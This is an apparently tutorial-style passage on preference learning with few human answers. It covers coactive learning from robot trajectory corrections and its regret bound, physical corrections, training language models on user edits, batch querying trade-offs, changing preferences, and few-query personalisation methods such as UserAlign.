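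Sometimes the robot ranks its trajectories correctly, but even the top ones are bad. The person can then move the arm by hand. When someone holds the wrist of the Baxter robot used for the checkout tasks, its motors cancel the arm's weight, so the arm is easy to guide to a new position. The robot then replaces one waypoint, an intermediate position on its path, with the new position. Jain and colleagues recommend this for starting to train a robot and for fixing a small error in an otherwise good trajectory.

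The PR2 robot used for household tasks lacks this weightless mode, so users correct its path by dragging a waypoint to a new place in a three-dimensional display. People found this harder than moving a real arm, and it required experience with the software.

### The proposals decide what the person corrects

This robot always shows its best guess and never chooses a trajectory to learn more from the person's reply, so the corrections cover only its current mistakes.

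The rule also leaves the weights unchanged when the owner accepts a proposal. If the first arbitrary path for the eggs had happened to be low and level, the owner would have accepted it, the difference would have been zero, and the weights would have stayed at zero. The robot would then have picked an arbitrary path again on the next task. A learner that updates a belief could instead count the acceptance as evidence of what the owner prefers.

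It still helps for the robot to show its best guess. In one test, Jain and colleagues had the user pick the best of five random trajectories instead of starting from the robot's top-ranked ones, and the robot learned more slowly. A correction is most useful when it contradicts the robot's ranking, and a correction to the top-ranked trajectory nearly always does. If the robot shows a trajectory it already ranks low, the person may replace it with one the robot already ranks higher, which would only confirm its current weights.

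In *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) describe learning from corrections as a division of labour in which the person does the exploring. A learner that supplies both options in a comparison must find good alternatives itself, whereas a correction gives it an alternative that it might have taken a long time to try.

### How much a correction has to improve

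The theory of coactive learning needs a measure of how good the corrections are. Shivaswamy and Joachims call a correction α-informative if it achieves at least a fraction α of the improvement that was possible:

R(returned) − R(shown) ≥ α × [R(best) − R(shown)] − ξ

R is the person's own reward, and α lies between 0 and 1. The slack ξ is the amount by which a correction falls short of the standard, or zero if it meets the standard. Suppose the cautious owner from the laptop example sees trajectory C (reward 4.5) and returns B (reward 5). The best trajectory, A, has a reward of 7, so her correction gains 0.5 of a possible 2.5, and α = 0.2. If the robot shows B and she returns C by mistake, the reward falls by 0.5 when it should have risen by at least 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so ξ = 0.9.

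The robot doesn't need to know α or ξ, which appear only in the proof that its regret falls. Let w* be the person's weights, w_t the robot's weights before round t, and Δ_t the difference φ(returned) − φ(shown). Let C be the maximum length of a feature list.

1. The robot's weights grow slowly. Adding Δ_t changes their squared length by 2 w_t·Δ_t + |Δ_t|². The robot showed its top-ranked trajectory, so by its current weights the returned one scores no higher, and w_t·Δ_t is at most zero. The difference between two feature lists is never longer than 2C. The squared length therefore grows by at most 4C² per round, and after T rounds the length is at most 2C√T.
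2. Each correction adds w*·Δ_t to the product of w* and the robot's weights. This is the improvement in the person's own reward, so after T rounds the product equals the total improvement from all the corrections.
3. The product of two vectors is never greater than the product of their lengths. The total improvement is therefore at most 2C|w*|√T.
4. Since the corrections are α-informative, α times the total shortfall of the proposals is at most the total improvement plus the total slack. Dividing by αT gives

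Regret over T rounds ≤ 2C|w*| / (α√T) + (1/(αT)) × sum of all ξ_t

If every correction improved the reward by the same amount, the total improvement would grow in proportion to T, but step 3 allows it to grow only with √T. Corrections must therefore bring less and less improvement on average. If the person always achieves a fixed share of the possible improvement, small improvements mean that the proposals are already nearly as good as the best.

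(Jain and colleagues repeat this proof for their robots. One line of it subtracts ξ where it should add it, but the final bound is right.)

The first step of the proof needs more care on a robot than in the original setting. It requires that the returned trajectory score no higher than the shown one under the robot's current weights. Re-ranking guarantees this because both trajectories come from the same ranked list. A person who moves the arm by hand, however, may create a trajectory that the planner never sampled and that the robot would have ranked first. The proof does not strictly cover such a round, but the correction does little harm because it agrees with the robot's current weights.

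### What the bound promises

If the corrections have no slack, the bound is proportional to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Halving α doubles the bound, so a person whose corrections achieve half as much must give four times as many to reach the same guarantee.

No two trajectories can differ in reward by more than 2C|w*|, so this is the worst regret possible. Dividing the bound by it leaves 1/(α√T), the guaranteed regret as a share of the worst case:

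| Rounds | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.89 | No guarantee |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.45 | No guarantee |
| 80 | 0.11 | 0.22 | No guarantee |
| 320 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.56 |

When corrections are small (α = 0.1), the theorem guarantees nothing for the first 100 rounds. Even with perfect corrections, it guarantees only that the average shortfall over five rounds is below 45% of the worst case. The theorem therefore can't explain why a robot would do well after a handful of corrections, and evidence that it does has to come from experiments.

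No learner can improve on the bound in every case. Shivaswamy and Joachims construct a sequence of tasks in which each involves a new feature, and the person wants the opposite of whatever the learner proposes for that feature. Nothing learned on one task helps with the next, so the learner is wrong every time, even though the person always returns the best option. Its average regret is then exactly 2/√T, which is also the bound for this case. A robot can do much better on real tasks because they share features.

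In practice, weak corrections also raise regret less than the formula suggests. Shivaswamy and Joachims simulated one search user whose lists always met the standard for α = 1, and another whose lists only had to meet the standard for α = 0.1. Regret was higher with the second user, but much less than ten times as high, because many of that user's corrections were better than required. In a similar simulation with film recommendations, regret had fallen substantially after a few tens of rounds at a moderate α.

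The bound also covers a learner that collects k corrections before it updates. Its first term then grows by a factor of √k, so a learner that updates after every ten corrections needs ten times as many rounds to reach the same guarantee. Bıyık and Sadigh's theorem for batches of ten questions gets worse by the same factor. Both results weaken because their proofs allow for the worst case.

### Corrections that lean one way

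The second term of the bound is the average slack divided by α, and it does not shrink as T grows. If corrections miss the standard for α = 0.25 by 0.05 on average, the term is 0.2 after both 20 rounds and 20,000.

Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that the bound holds on average even if each correction is α-informative only in expectation. An unsteady hand that sometimes pushes the arm too far and sometimes not far enough therefore adds no slack, as long as the corrections help enough on average. Consistent errors do add slack, as when an owner who would prefer to keep the cup low always raises the arm to steer it away from the laptop, because that is the easiest way to move it. Each correction then adds to the weight on height, and further corrections of the same kind make the mistake worse.

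Tolerance also counts as slack. If an owner accepts a proposal that falls 0.3 short of the best one, they provide no improvement when an improvement of α × 0.3 was expected. The slack is therefore ξ = α × 0.3, and dividing it by α adds the full 0.3 to the regret bound for that round. The robot may therefore keep making proposals of this quality indefinitely, which is reasonable because the owner never found them worth correcting.

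When Shivaswamy and Joachims based the simulated corrections on real relevance ratings, which no weighted sum of their features fits exactly, regret levelled off above zero. The theorem allows for this, but it does not help a designer tell whether a robot has stopped improving because its teacher is biased or because it lacks a feature.

### Tests on household and checkout tasks

Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, tested the perceptron on 16 grocery checkout tasks with a Baxter robot. The later journal version added 35 household tasks with a PR2 robot. The tasks include pouring water, moving eggs, carrying liquids past electronic devices, and handling a knife near a person.

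To measure the results, Jain and colleagues had experts rate 1,300 checkout trajectories and 2,100 household trajectories from 1 to 5. They never gave these ratings to the perceptron. Ranking quality in the table is the rating of the robot's top-ranked trajectory divided by the rating of the best one available, so 1 is perfect. Each figure is an average over 20 corrections, and the two learning methods started untrained.

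| Method | Checkout | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Path planner without preferences | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Preferences written by hand | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Online maximum-margin planning | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Trajectory Preference Perceptron | 0.89 | 0.85 |

A programmer can easily write a rule that a glass of water should stay upright, but a rule against moving heavy things over fragile ones is harder to write, and the hand-written preferences did poorly.

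Maximum-margin planning, an older method, learns from an expert's demonstrations by finding weights that score the demonstrated trajectory above all others by a clear margin. Jain and colleagues had no ideal demonstrations, so their online version treats every correction as an ideal demonstration. In the egg example, it would take (0.2, 0.5) as the ideal path after the first round and perhaps (0.1, 0.9) a few rounds later. No weights can make both paths best for the same task, and such contradictions accumulate. The gap between 0.89 and 0.45 therefore measures how much performance suffers when the method treats improvements as ideals, and it is little evidence of how well maximum-margin planning does with good demonstrations. Jain and colleagues did give the older method one advantage by choosing its main setting in hindsight.

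They also compared an untrained perceptron with one that had already learned from corrections on similar tasks. The new tasks had a different object, a different environment, or both. The pretrained robot started with better rankings in all three cases, and the untrained one eventually caught up. Pretraining therefore reduces the number of corrections needed at the start, when the proposals are worst. Changing both the object and the environment was harder than changing only one.

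The most quoted result compares the perceptron with a ranking program trained directly on the experts' ratings. On new tasks the ranking program did better at first, but the perceptron overtook it after about five corrections on average. The ranking program made one prediction per task and could not learn from the corrections, so the comparison shows that a few corrections on the task itself can help more than many ratings from other tasks, but not that five corrections can replace the ratings in general.

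### Seven people

In the study with real users, five people trained Baxter and two trained the PR2. They were undergraduates who had no part in the research, and the two who used the PR2 already knew its software. Each person received ten tasks of increasing difficulty and corrected the robot until satisfied with its top-ranked trajectory.

On Baxter, users needed an average of about three re-rankings and two corrections by hand per task, which took 5.5 minutes. The averages for individual users ranged from 4.6 to 7.8 minutes. Users moved the arm by hand more often on the harder tasks, where they needed to fix a particular waypoint precisely.

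The users then rated the results from 1 to 5. The five Baxter users gave their own trajectories average ratings between 3.0 and 4.4. Jain and colleagues report that people's ratings of their own trajectories differed from their ratings of other users' trajectories by 0.6 on average, and conclude that preferences varied slightly. But this figure leaves out the direction of the differences. Two of the five users rated the other users' trajectories higher than their own, and when direction is included, people rated their own only 0.24 higher on average. That is little evidence that the robot had learned preferences specific to each user.

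A study of this size can show that the system works on a real robot and that some people without robotics training can use it within minutes. It is too small to predict how long another person would need or how many people would fail. The users decided when to stop and rated their own work, and nobody trained the robot another way for comparison. Jain and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

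### Pushing a robot that is already moving

The corrections described so far happen before the robot carries out its plan or between attempts. People also push, pull and twist robots during a movement. Engineers traditionally treated a push as a disturbance, so the robot gave way and then returned to its old path. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) treats the push as evidence about the reward function, and the robot changes its plan before the movement is over. The paper's user study suggests that the robot then does the task better and the person works less.

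A push rarely changes only what the person intended. Suppose someone presses the arm down to bring the eggs closer to the table and also tilts the carton a little. Height falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and levelness falls from 0.5 to 0.2. A perceptron would change its weights by (−0.4, −0.3) and learn to favor a tilted carton. If pushing the arm down always tilts the carton, the error is consistent, and more corrections will not remove it.

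Bajcsy, Dragan and two colleagues addressed this problem in *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI announced in *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018). As the paper's title suggests, the remedy is to learn about one feature at a time. In the simplest version, the robot could change only the weight of the feature that the push changed most, which here gives (−0.4, 0), so the tilt has no effect. However, someone who wants to change both features has to push twice. Losey and colleagues later included ways to reduce unintended learning in a general account of physical corrections, and they report better task performance and more satisfied users.

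A person may also make several related pushes, such as first moving the arm away from an obstacle and then steadying it. Most methods that learn during the movement treat each push separately. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) presents a method that interprets the pushes together, which matters if one push partly undoes the side effects of another.

None of this helps if the person cares about something the robot has no feature for. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, point out that even a robot that tracks its uncertainty about which reward function is correct then goes wrong, because it assumes that one of its candidates is. If an owner pushes the arm away from a sleeping cat and the robot's only features are height and levelness, it will interpret the push as a preference about height or levelness.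 Mehta and Losey (2023), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, avoid a fixed list of features and learn one reward model from all three kinds of input in the title.

### Edits to a language model's drafts

People who use a language model to write emails or reports often correct its drafts, because they need the finished text. Tucker and colleagues use these edits for coactive learning. They treat the edited text as better than the draft and train the model on the pair with direct preference optimisation, which makes the edited text more probable relative to the draft without training a separate reward model.

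Their regret bound does not require a weighted sum. It keeps the slack term and replaces the first term with the total improvement from the edits, divided by αT. For a weighted sum, this total can't exceed 2C|w*|√T, which recovers the earlier bound. Nobody has a comparable limit for a large neural network, so in that case the bound is small only if the total stays small relative to T during training, which the theorem does not guarantee.

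In the experiments, a second language model, trained on existing preference data, edited the drafts in place of a human user. In some runs it returned a text only slightly better than the draft, and in others it rewrote only the end. Rewriting the last five tokens (words or pieces of words) was enough for a model with 7 billion parameters to get better at summarising forum posts. In further runs, the simulated user returned its best attempt even when this was worse than the draft. The learner still improved, although such attempts became more common as it did, eventually making up over 35% of the corrections on summaries and over 45% on an assistant task.

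Tucker and colleagues then tested whether the model learned more from edits or from ordinary comparisons between two of its own drafts, using GPT-4 as the judge. After learning from edits, the model beat its untrained version 67% of the time on summaries and 59% on the assistant task, compared with 56% and 54% after learning from comparisons. Much of this advantage probably comes from the simulated editor, which added text that the learner could not yet have written, as a skilled human writer would. However, training used tens of thousands of pairs, far more than one person could provide by editing emails.

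Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, compare training the model to reproduce the edited text with training it to prefer the edited text to the draft. Maximum-margin planning and the perceptron differed in the same way, since the first treats a correction as a target and the second treats it as an improvement. They used 20,000 simulated edits of summaries and 10,000 of emails. A thorough editor fixed everything it disliked, while a partial editor fixed only some of it each time. The table shows how much editing a thorough editor still had to do after training, relative to the length of the draft, so lower is better.

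| Use of the edits | Summaries, thorough | Summaries, partial | Emails, thorough | Emails, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| As a target | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| As a preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models in use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

No method was best in every setting. On summaries, training the model to reproduce the edited text worked much better when the editor was thorough. That fits the theory, since a partly edited text is not yet what the user wants. Training the model to prefer the edited text to the original depended less on the editor, but in one case it made summaries worse than no training. Misra and colleagues found that models trained this way tended to repeat themselves.

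The last row is the most relevant to learning from few corrections. The program started with all three trained models and spent 200 rounds with a new user finding out which one needed the least editing. These users were also language models. Choosing among a few prepared models takes far fewer edits than training one, but the result can't be better than the best of them.

People also correct a model without editing anything. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) note that users rephrase a request, show frustration or change the subject when a reply disappoints them. A model can often recognise these signals even when it failed at the task. The signals show that the reply was poor but do not supply a better one, so they carry less information than an edit.

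Learning from real edits calls for caution. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined 30,000 medical notes that an AI product had drafted and clinicians had edited. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contain something the model's input did not support, such as an observation the clinician never said aloud. These edits may well have improved the notes, but a model that learns to produce such notes from the same input has to invent the missing facts.

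Jeong and colleagues trained a model to draft hospital discharge summaries, using simulated edits based on what clinicians had written. Training on all the edits brought the drafts closer to the clinicians' versions but also added unsupported statements. When they first removed the unsupported edits and those that reflected one clinician's personal style, the model kept much of the improvement and mostly stayed with the facts in its input. Removing unsupported edits would suit any learner. Removing edits that reflect personal style suits a product that serves many clinicians, but a learner meant to fit one person would need those edits.

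## Balancing few answers against quick adaptation

Teaching a learner takes answers and waiting time from a person and involves some delay, and reducing one of these three usually increases another. Delay here means the number of answers the person gives before the learner has adapted to earlier ones. For example, if the learner asks questions in batches of ten, a person whose first answer shows that she is impatient may face nine more questions meant to find that out.

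### How many extra questions a batch can afford

In Bıyık and Sadigh's tests on the simulated car, composing questions one at a time took 79.2 seconds per question, while successive elimination in batches of ten took 5.5 seconds per question. If the person needs another 10 seconds to watch two trajectories and answer, sixty questions take 89 minutes one at a time and 15.5 minutes in batches. The batch learner finishes first unless it needs more than 5.8 times as many questions as the one-at-a-time learner.

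This comparison favours batches, because the single-question learner composed each question by a slow continuous search, while the batch learner picked from a ready-made pool. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge this, but reply that many processors can share the work of preparing a pool. They add that even with a prepared pool, a single-question learner would have to draw new weight vectors and search the pool again after every answer, rather than once per batch.

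The published times allow a rough check of this reply. Questions took an average of 5.5 seconds each, or 55 seconds per batch of ten. All four batch methods took between 5.3 and 5.7 seconds per question, although they select questions quite differently, so nearly all of the 55 seconds must go to the steps they share, sampling the weights and scoring the pool. A learner that took one question at a time from the same pool would repeat those steps before each question, and so need about 55 seconds per question instead of 79. Batches would then be faster overall unless they needed 4.2 times as many questions. The prepared pool accounts for about a third of the time saved, and sharing one update among ten questions accounts for the rest.

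Biyik and colleagues measured the times again in 2024 and got 36.4 seconds for a single question about the car and about 3 seconds in batches. With these times, the limit is about 3.6 times as many questions, or 3.1 if both learners use the pool. They report no time for single questions on the Fetch arm, because its movements have too many dimensions for the continuous search to finish in reasonable time.

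More generally, let a be the time the person takes to answer, c the computing time for one update and b the batch size. Batches save time as long as the number of questions grows by less than a factor of

(a + c) / (a + c/b)

With 10 seconds per answer and batches of ten, this gives:

| Computing time for one update | Batches win unless they need this many times as many questions |
|---|---|
| 55 seconds | 4.2 |
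| 30 seconds | 3.1 |
| 5 seconds | 1.4 |
| 1 second | 1.1 |

Batches also help less when the person answers slowly. If the person takes 30 seconds per answer, the factor for a 55-second update falls from 4.2 to 2.4.

The calculations that score the pool are independent of one another, so a modern graphics processor can do them quickly. The random walk that draws the weight vectors is harder to speed up, because each step starts from the previous one. Still, a designer with a few features and a good computer is probably nearer the bottom of the table than the top, and at the bottom, saving time is a poor reason to use batches.

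Batches let several people answer at once. If each answer takes 10 seconds, ten people who want the same thing can finish a batch of ten questions in 10 seconds. A learner that waits for each answer before asking the next question can use only one person at a time, so it needs 100 seconds. Batches also require less retraining, which matters when the reward model is slow to fit, as a Gaussian process is. Sixty answers in batches of ten require six rounds of fitting instead of 60.

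Biyik and colleagues also compared how well the methods had learned simulated people's preferences after four minutes, averaging over 100 runs per task. Their determinantal method did clearly better than both single questions and random ones. But the single-question learner took 36.4 seconds to generate each question about the car, so it had time for only six. Each question about the swimming robot took 146 seconds, so it had time for one. The simulated people answered instantly. If a real person needed 10 seconds per answer, four minutes would be enough for five single questions about the car. The batch learner would collect about 17 answers in that time but would not yet have used the last seven.

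### Starting with small batches

Bıyık and Sadigh tested different batch sizes for successive elimination on the abstract control problem, with ten runs for each size. Biyik and colleagues did the same for the determinantal method on the car, with 100 runs, and kept the shortlist at 20 times the batch size. Both papers describe a trade-off in which larger batches take less computing per question but require more questions. Neither gives the number of extra questions, so a designer can't compare their results with the limits in the table above.

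Fairly small batches remove most of the waiting time and still let the learner adapt quickly. If an update takes 55 seconds, the waiting time per question is 11 seconds in batches of five, 5.5 in batches of ten and 1.1 in batches of 50. A batch of five removes four-fifths of the wait compared with updating after every answer. Going from ten to 50 saves only another 4.4 seconds per question, and the learner can't adapt until it has 50 answers.

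Both papers propose starting a session with small batches and enlarging them as it goes on, because early answers are more informative than later ones, but neither tests the idea. For example, a learner could divide 60 questions into batches of 1, 2, 4, 8, 15 and 30, which would take six rounds of computing, the same as six batches of ten.

| Schedule | Answers received before each new batch |
|---|---|
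| Six batches of ten | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 |
| Growing batches | 0, 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 |

With growing batches, the learner adapts three times before the fixed schedule lets it adapt once, but it chooses the last 30 questions all at once. This does little harm if the belief is hardly changing by then, but if the person changes their mind partway through those questions, the learner can't adjust the rest.

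### Asking compared with being corrected

A robot that learns from corrections can adapt after each one, which keeps its delay as short as possible, and its owner has to make an effort only when it is wrong. Suppose a robot considers its owner equally likely to be cautious or impatient. If it asks a question, the owner always has to answer. If it instead proposes the trajectory a cautious owner would like best, the owner has to correct it only if they are impatient. That averages half a correction, and the cup reaches its destination either way.

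An informative question may not help with the current task. Biyik and colleagues point out that a learner can find the true weights by comparing only bad trajectories, as long as the questions cover the features well. A person could therefore answer 60 informative questions without seeing a trajectory they would accept.

Learning from corrections takes more of the owner's attention than the corrections themselves, because the owner has to watch each proposal to notice a mistake. Corrections can also leave a weight untested indefinitely. For example, if furniture makes every path past the laptop equally slow, even a thousand corrections will not teach the robot how fast to go once the owner moves the furniture. A single question about speed would have been informative.

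A designer can look for such gaps by summing, for each feature, the squared differences between the proposed and returned trajectories. If a total is near zero, the corrections contain no evidence about that feature's weight, and the robot can ask about that feature alone.

Some methods fall between asking and proposing. In one version of re-ranking that Jain and colleagues tested, the robot showed its five top-ranked trajectories, and the person watched them all and picked the best. Because the robot already ranks all five highly, it can use the chosen one for the current task as well as learn from the choice. But the person has to watch all five each time, even when the first was good enough.

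A robot can also ask questions during a task. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) has people compare possible next actions instead of complete trajectories, and judges a method by how well the robot does the task for a given number of questions. The robot must decide when to interrupt as well as what to ask. The paper compares its rule for when to interrupt with two simpler ones, in which the robot interrupts at random or whenever it is too uncertain about the value of its best action.

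*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents a method that selects questions that help to find good behaviour, instead of ones that make the reward estimate equally accurate everywhere. In the paper's introductory example, this takes two questions instead of four. Like the maximum-regret rule of Wilde and colleagues, the method ties what a question teaches more closely to what the owner needs from the robot.

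### When a person changes their mind

The methods so far assume that the person's weights stay the same, so an answer from last year counts as much as one from today. Suppose a cautious owner gives the cautious answer 90% of the time, and an impatient owner gives the opposite answer 90% of the time. Each cautious answer multiplies the odds that she is cautious by 9. After ten such answers, the odds are about 3.5 billion to 1. If she then becomes impatient, it takes ten impatient answers to bring the odds back to even and an eleventh to make impatience more likely. After 200 cautious answers, it would take 201 impatient ones.

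A simple remedy is to discount old evidence. Before adding each new answer, the learner multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a factor d, such as 0.8:

new log odds = d × old log odds ± log 9

The latest answer then counts fully, the one before it counts 0.8, the one before that 0.64, and so on. Ten old answers together weigh as much as 4.46 new ones. After three new answers in the other direction, the old ones weigh 2.29 and the new ones slightly more, at 2.44. The probability that the owner is impatient is now 0.58, and a fourth new answer raises it to 0.92.

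The total weight of all past answers can't exceed 1/(1 − d), which is 5 when d is 0.8. This limits how certain the learner can become, but it also means that a long history can't indefinitely keep the learner from adapting to new answers.

| Discount factor d | Maximum weight of past answers | New answers needed after ten old ones | New answers needed after a very long history |
|---|---|---|---|
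| 1 (no discount) | No limit | 11 | One more than the history |
| 0.95 | 20 | 7 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The cap matters mainly when answers are weak. Five decisive answers, at 9 to 1 each, still give odds of 59,049 to 1. But when the learner asks about trajectories A and B to tell the cautious owner from the slightly less cautious one, a choice of A favors the cautious owner by only about 1.2 to 1. With d at 0.8, even if the owner picks A every time, the learner can never become more than about 72% sure that she is the cautious one.

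A learner that adapts after three new answers will also adapt after three slips in a row. If the person slips 10% of the time, the chance that three given answers are all slips is 1 in 1,000, but at 25% it is 1 in 64. Discounting older answers also weakens evidence about preferences that haven't changed. For example, after five questions about speed alone, the earlier evidence about clearance counts for a third as much as before.

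Discounting suits a lasting change, but some preferences switch back and forth for a reason. *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries* (Basu, Bıyık and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a calm driver who becomes competitive after another car cuts in. A learner with one fixed set of weights treats such a change as a mistake by the driver. Suppose the driver is calm half the time and rushed the other half, with the cautious owner's weights when calm and the impatient owner's when rushed. She would pick the safer option about half the time overall, and a fixed learner would infer that she hardly cares which she gets.

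The method of Basu and colleagues gives each mood, or mode, its own weights. A further set of weights β for each mode describes which experiences lead to it. With two modes, and no prior tendency towards either, the probability of being in mode 1 after watching a trajectory ξ is

P(mode 1) = exp(β₁·φ(ξ)) / [exp(β₁·φ(ξ)) + exp(β₂·φ(ξ))]

To learn these weights, the program asks linked questions:

1. It shows an opening scene, such as a car cutting in, which sets the person's mood.
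2. The person chooses between two continuations of that scene.
3. The person then chooses between two continuations of the trajectory they have just picked.

The program never observes the person's mood, so it computes the probability of both answers for every possible sequence of moods and adds these probabilities together. For example, suppose the driver becomes rushed with probability 0.8 after a car cuts in and 0.2 after an uneventful opening. After the car cuts in, she picks the safer continuation with probability 0.2 × 0.88 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.27. After the uneventful opening, that probability is 0.73. The opening scene explains a difference in her choices that would otherwise look like inconsistency.

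This flexibility requires more answers. A two-mode driver has two sets of reward weights and one set of switching weights, because only the difference between β₁ and β₂ matters. That is three times as many numbers as a fixed reward function needs. Basu and colleagues report that their method learned changing preferences efficiently in driving simulations, but this result covers only simulated drivers whose moods changed in the way the model describes. Their method uses volume removal to choose questions. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), which extends the account of this method, notes that information gain could be used instead to avoid the weaknesses of volume removal.

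The same problem arises when a language model trains on comparisons from different times. According to *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024), ordinary preference training treats a change in preferences as errors in the data, and it learns the old preference if most of the comparisons are old. The paper's method, a version of direct preference optimisation that allows for drift, did significantly better than ordinary training when preferences had changed strongly, and equally well when they had not changed. However, these results come from stored datasets, which have far more evidence to spare than a session of a few dozen answers.

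Sometimes the person's taste is stable, but they are still discovering it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) gives the example of someone who tries different ways of organising a desk to see what works. In its model, the person tells the robot which option to try and learns from the result. A robot that accounts for this learning can help the person try more options instead of settling on the first request.

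*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) finds evidence that treating a person as unchanging does harm when they are still learning what they want. It also finds that people who are learning can be more informative than people who already know what they want, because their behaviour as they learn can distinguish between reward functions that lead to the same final behaviour. A system that discards early answers would lose this information, so discounting them is a cruder remedy than modelling how the person learns.

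### Using other people's answers

A learner can ask a new person fewer questions by using other people's answers, if people agree enough. Most people in Bıyık and Sadigh's study agreed about driving, so if 70 answers are enough for that task, ten people who agree could give seven each. But a robot learning to toss from everyone's answers together would probably aim for the farther basket and disappoint the three people in ten who preferred the nearer one.

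Jain and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in the checkout task. Two of the five people who trained the Baxter robot gave low ratings to a program trained on experts' ratings. The researchers suggest that these two users' preferences may have differed from the experts'.

If the learner counts a hundred pooled answers from other people as if the new person had given them, the person's own few answers can't outweigh them. The learner can instead treat the earlier people as evidence of how common each preference is. In the tossing task, it would then start with a probability of 0.7 for the farther basket and 0.3 for the nearer one. The next table shows the probability it assigns to the new person's true preference, if each answer multiplies the odds of the preference it supports by 9 and the person makes no slips.

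| New person and starting belief | Before any answer | After one answer | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either preference, no pooled data | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Prefers the farther basket, pooled data | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Prefers the nearer basket, pooled data | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.97 |

The pooled data help most before the first answer, and by the second answer they hardly matter. Similarly, Jain and colleagues' pretrained robots started ahead on new tasks, but the untrained ones caught up. Someone with minority preferences starts slightly worse off, but one or two answers are enough to correct this.

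### Adapting a language model to one user

Companies usually train language models on comparisons pooled from many people. Developers can then fit a model to one user in several ways, which differ in what the user has to supply and what must exist beforehand. Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) survey these methods in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*.

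| Way to personalise | What the user supplies | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model on the user's data | Many comparisons | A general model |
| Follow a written description or examples | Text that states the preference | A general model |
| Combine models trained for different goals | A weight for each goal | Several trained models |
| Fit personal weights in a shared preference model | Comparisons | Comparisons from many other users |
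| Choose among ready-made replies | A few comparisons | A general model |

Pădurean and colleagues propose a method of the last kind, called UserAlign. When a user makes a request, such as asking what to cook for dinner, the program works as follows:

1. The model writes 20 different replies, or draws 40 images. To add variety, it writes half of them after first listing interests that different users might have.
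2. A separate pretrained program turns each reply into a list of numbers, 64 for text and 512 for an image. These take the place of hand-written features, and the user's reward is again a weighted sum.
3. The learner estimates the weights from the answers so far and takes the reply with the highest reward as its current choice.
4. As a challenger, it picks the reply that could beat the current choice by the largest margin under any weights it still considers possible.
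5. The user picks the better of the two, and the learner returns to step 3.

The learner can stop when no challenger could be better by more than a set margin, or after a fixed number of questions.

The method is quick because it assumes every answer is correct. Each answer permanently removes all the weights that disagree with it, whereas the answer model used earlier only makes them less likely. Pădurean and colleagues argue that this is realistic in a short session about one request, where people usually know what they want. But a user who slips on 12% of questions, as the cautious owner does when choosing between A and B, has a 72% chance of slipping at least once in ten answers, and a single slip permanently removes the user's true weights. If contradictory answers leave no weights, the program falls back on its best single estimate.

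Pădurean and colleagues first tested UserAlign with another language model simulating the users. On questions about food, the simulated users preferred UserAlign's final reply to the model's default one in 100% of cases, after an average of 11.4 comparisons. The figure was 90% for a learner that used 20 random questions. It was only 85% for a version of UserAlign that allowed for mistaken answers, even though that version used 199 questions, the most the test permitted. The simulated users answered very consistently, which suits a method that assumes there are no mistakes.

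They then recruited 960 people through an online marketplace for small tasks. Half answered according to their own taste, and the rest played a character described to them. Each combination of method and condition had about 120 sessions.

| Method and whose taste | Food, 5 questions | Food, 10 questions | Images, 10 questions | Images, 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, own taste | 73% | 77% | 78% | 79% |
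| UserAlign, own taste | 79% | 86% | 80% | 82% |
| Random questions, character's taste | 72% | 78% | 76% | 82% |
| UserAlign, character's taste | 83% | 89% | 82% | 90% |

A reply picked at random won between 42% and 47% of the time, so a few comparisons helped under either method. UserAlign did better than random questions in every column. However, when people judged images by their own taste, which is closer to ordinary use than playing a character, its lead was only two to three percentage points, small enough to be due to chance.

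A simpler method might do about as well. The program could show two replies, keep the winner, and compare it with each remaining reply in turn, without estimating any weights. A consistent user would find the best of 20 replies in 19 comparisons. UserAlign took an average of 19.1 comparisons for food and 20.7 for travel when it ran until no challenger could be even slightly better, so it saved no comparisons. Its advantage would have to come from stopping early or searching a larger pool.

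In a test with a pool of 1,000 replies, UserAlign beat the default reply 87% of the time after five questions, 91% after ten and 97% after 20. Five comparisons by the simple method would find the best of six replies. If users were consistent and the default reply were no better or worse on average than the others, the best of six would beat it 6/7 of the time, or 86%, rising to 92% after ten questions and 95% after 20. Because these estimates depend on those assumptions, they don't show that the simple method is equally good. But Pădurean and colleagues did not test the simple method, and a comparison with random questions can't show whether estimating the weights is worthwhile.

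The "few" questions are also counted per request. UserAlign starts over with each new request, and Pădurean and colleagues leave the use of earlier answers to future work. Ten comparisons are a lot to ask of someone who wants one idea for dinner, but they would be reasonable if the program could keep the resulting weights and use them for a year of suggestions. It would then have to cope with the user's slips and changes of mind.

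### Which arrangement suits which situation

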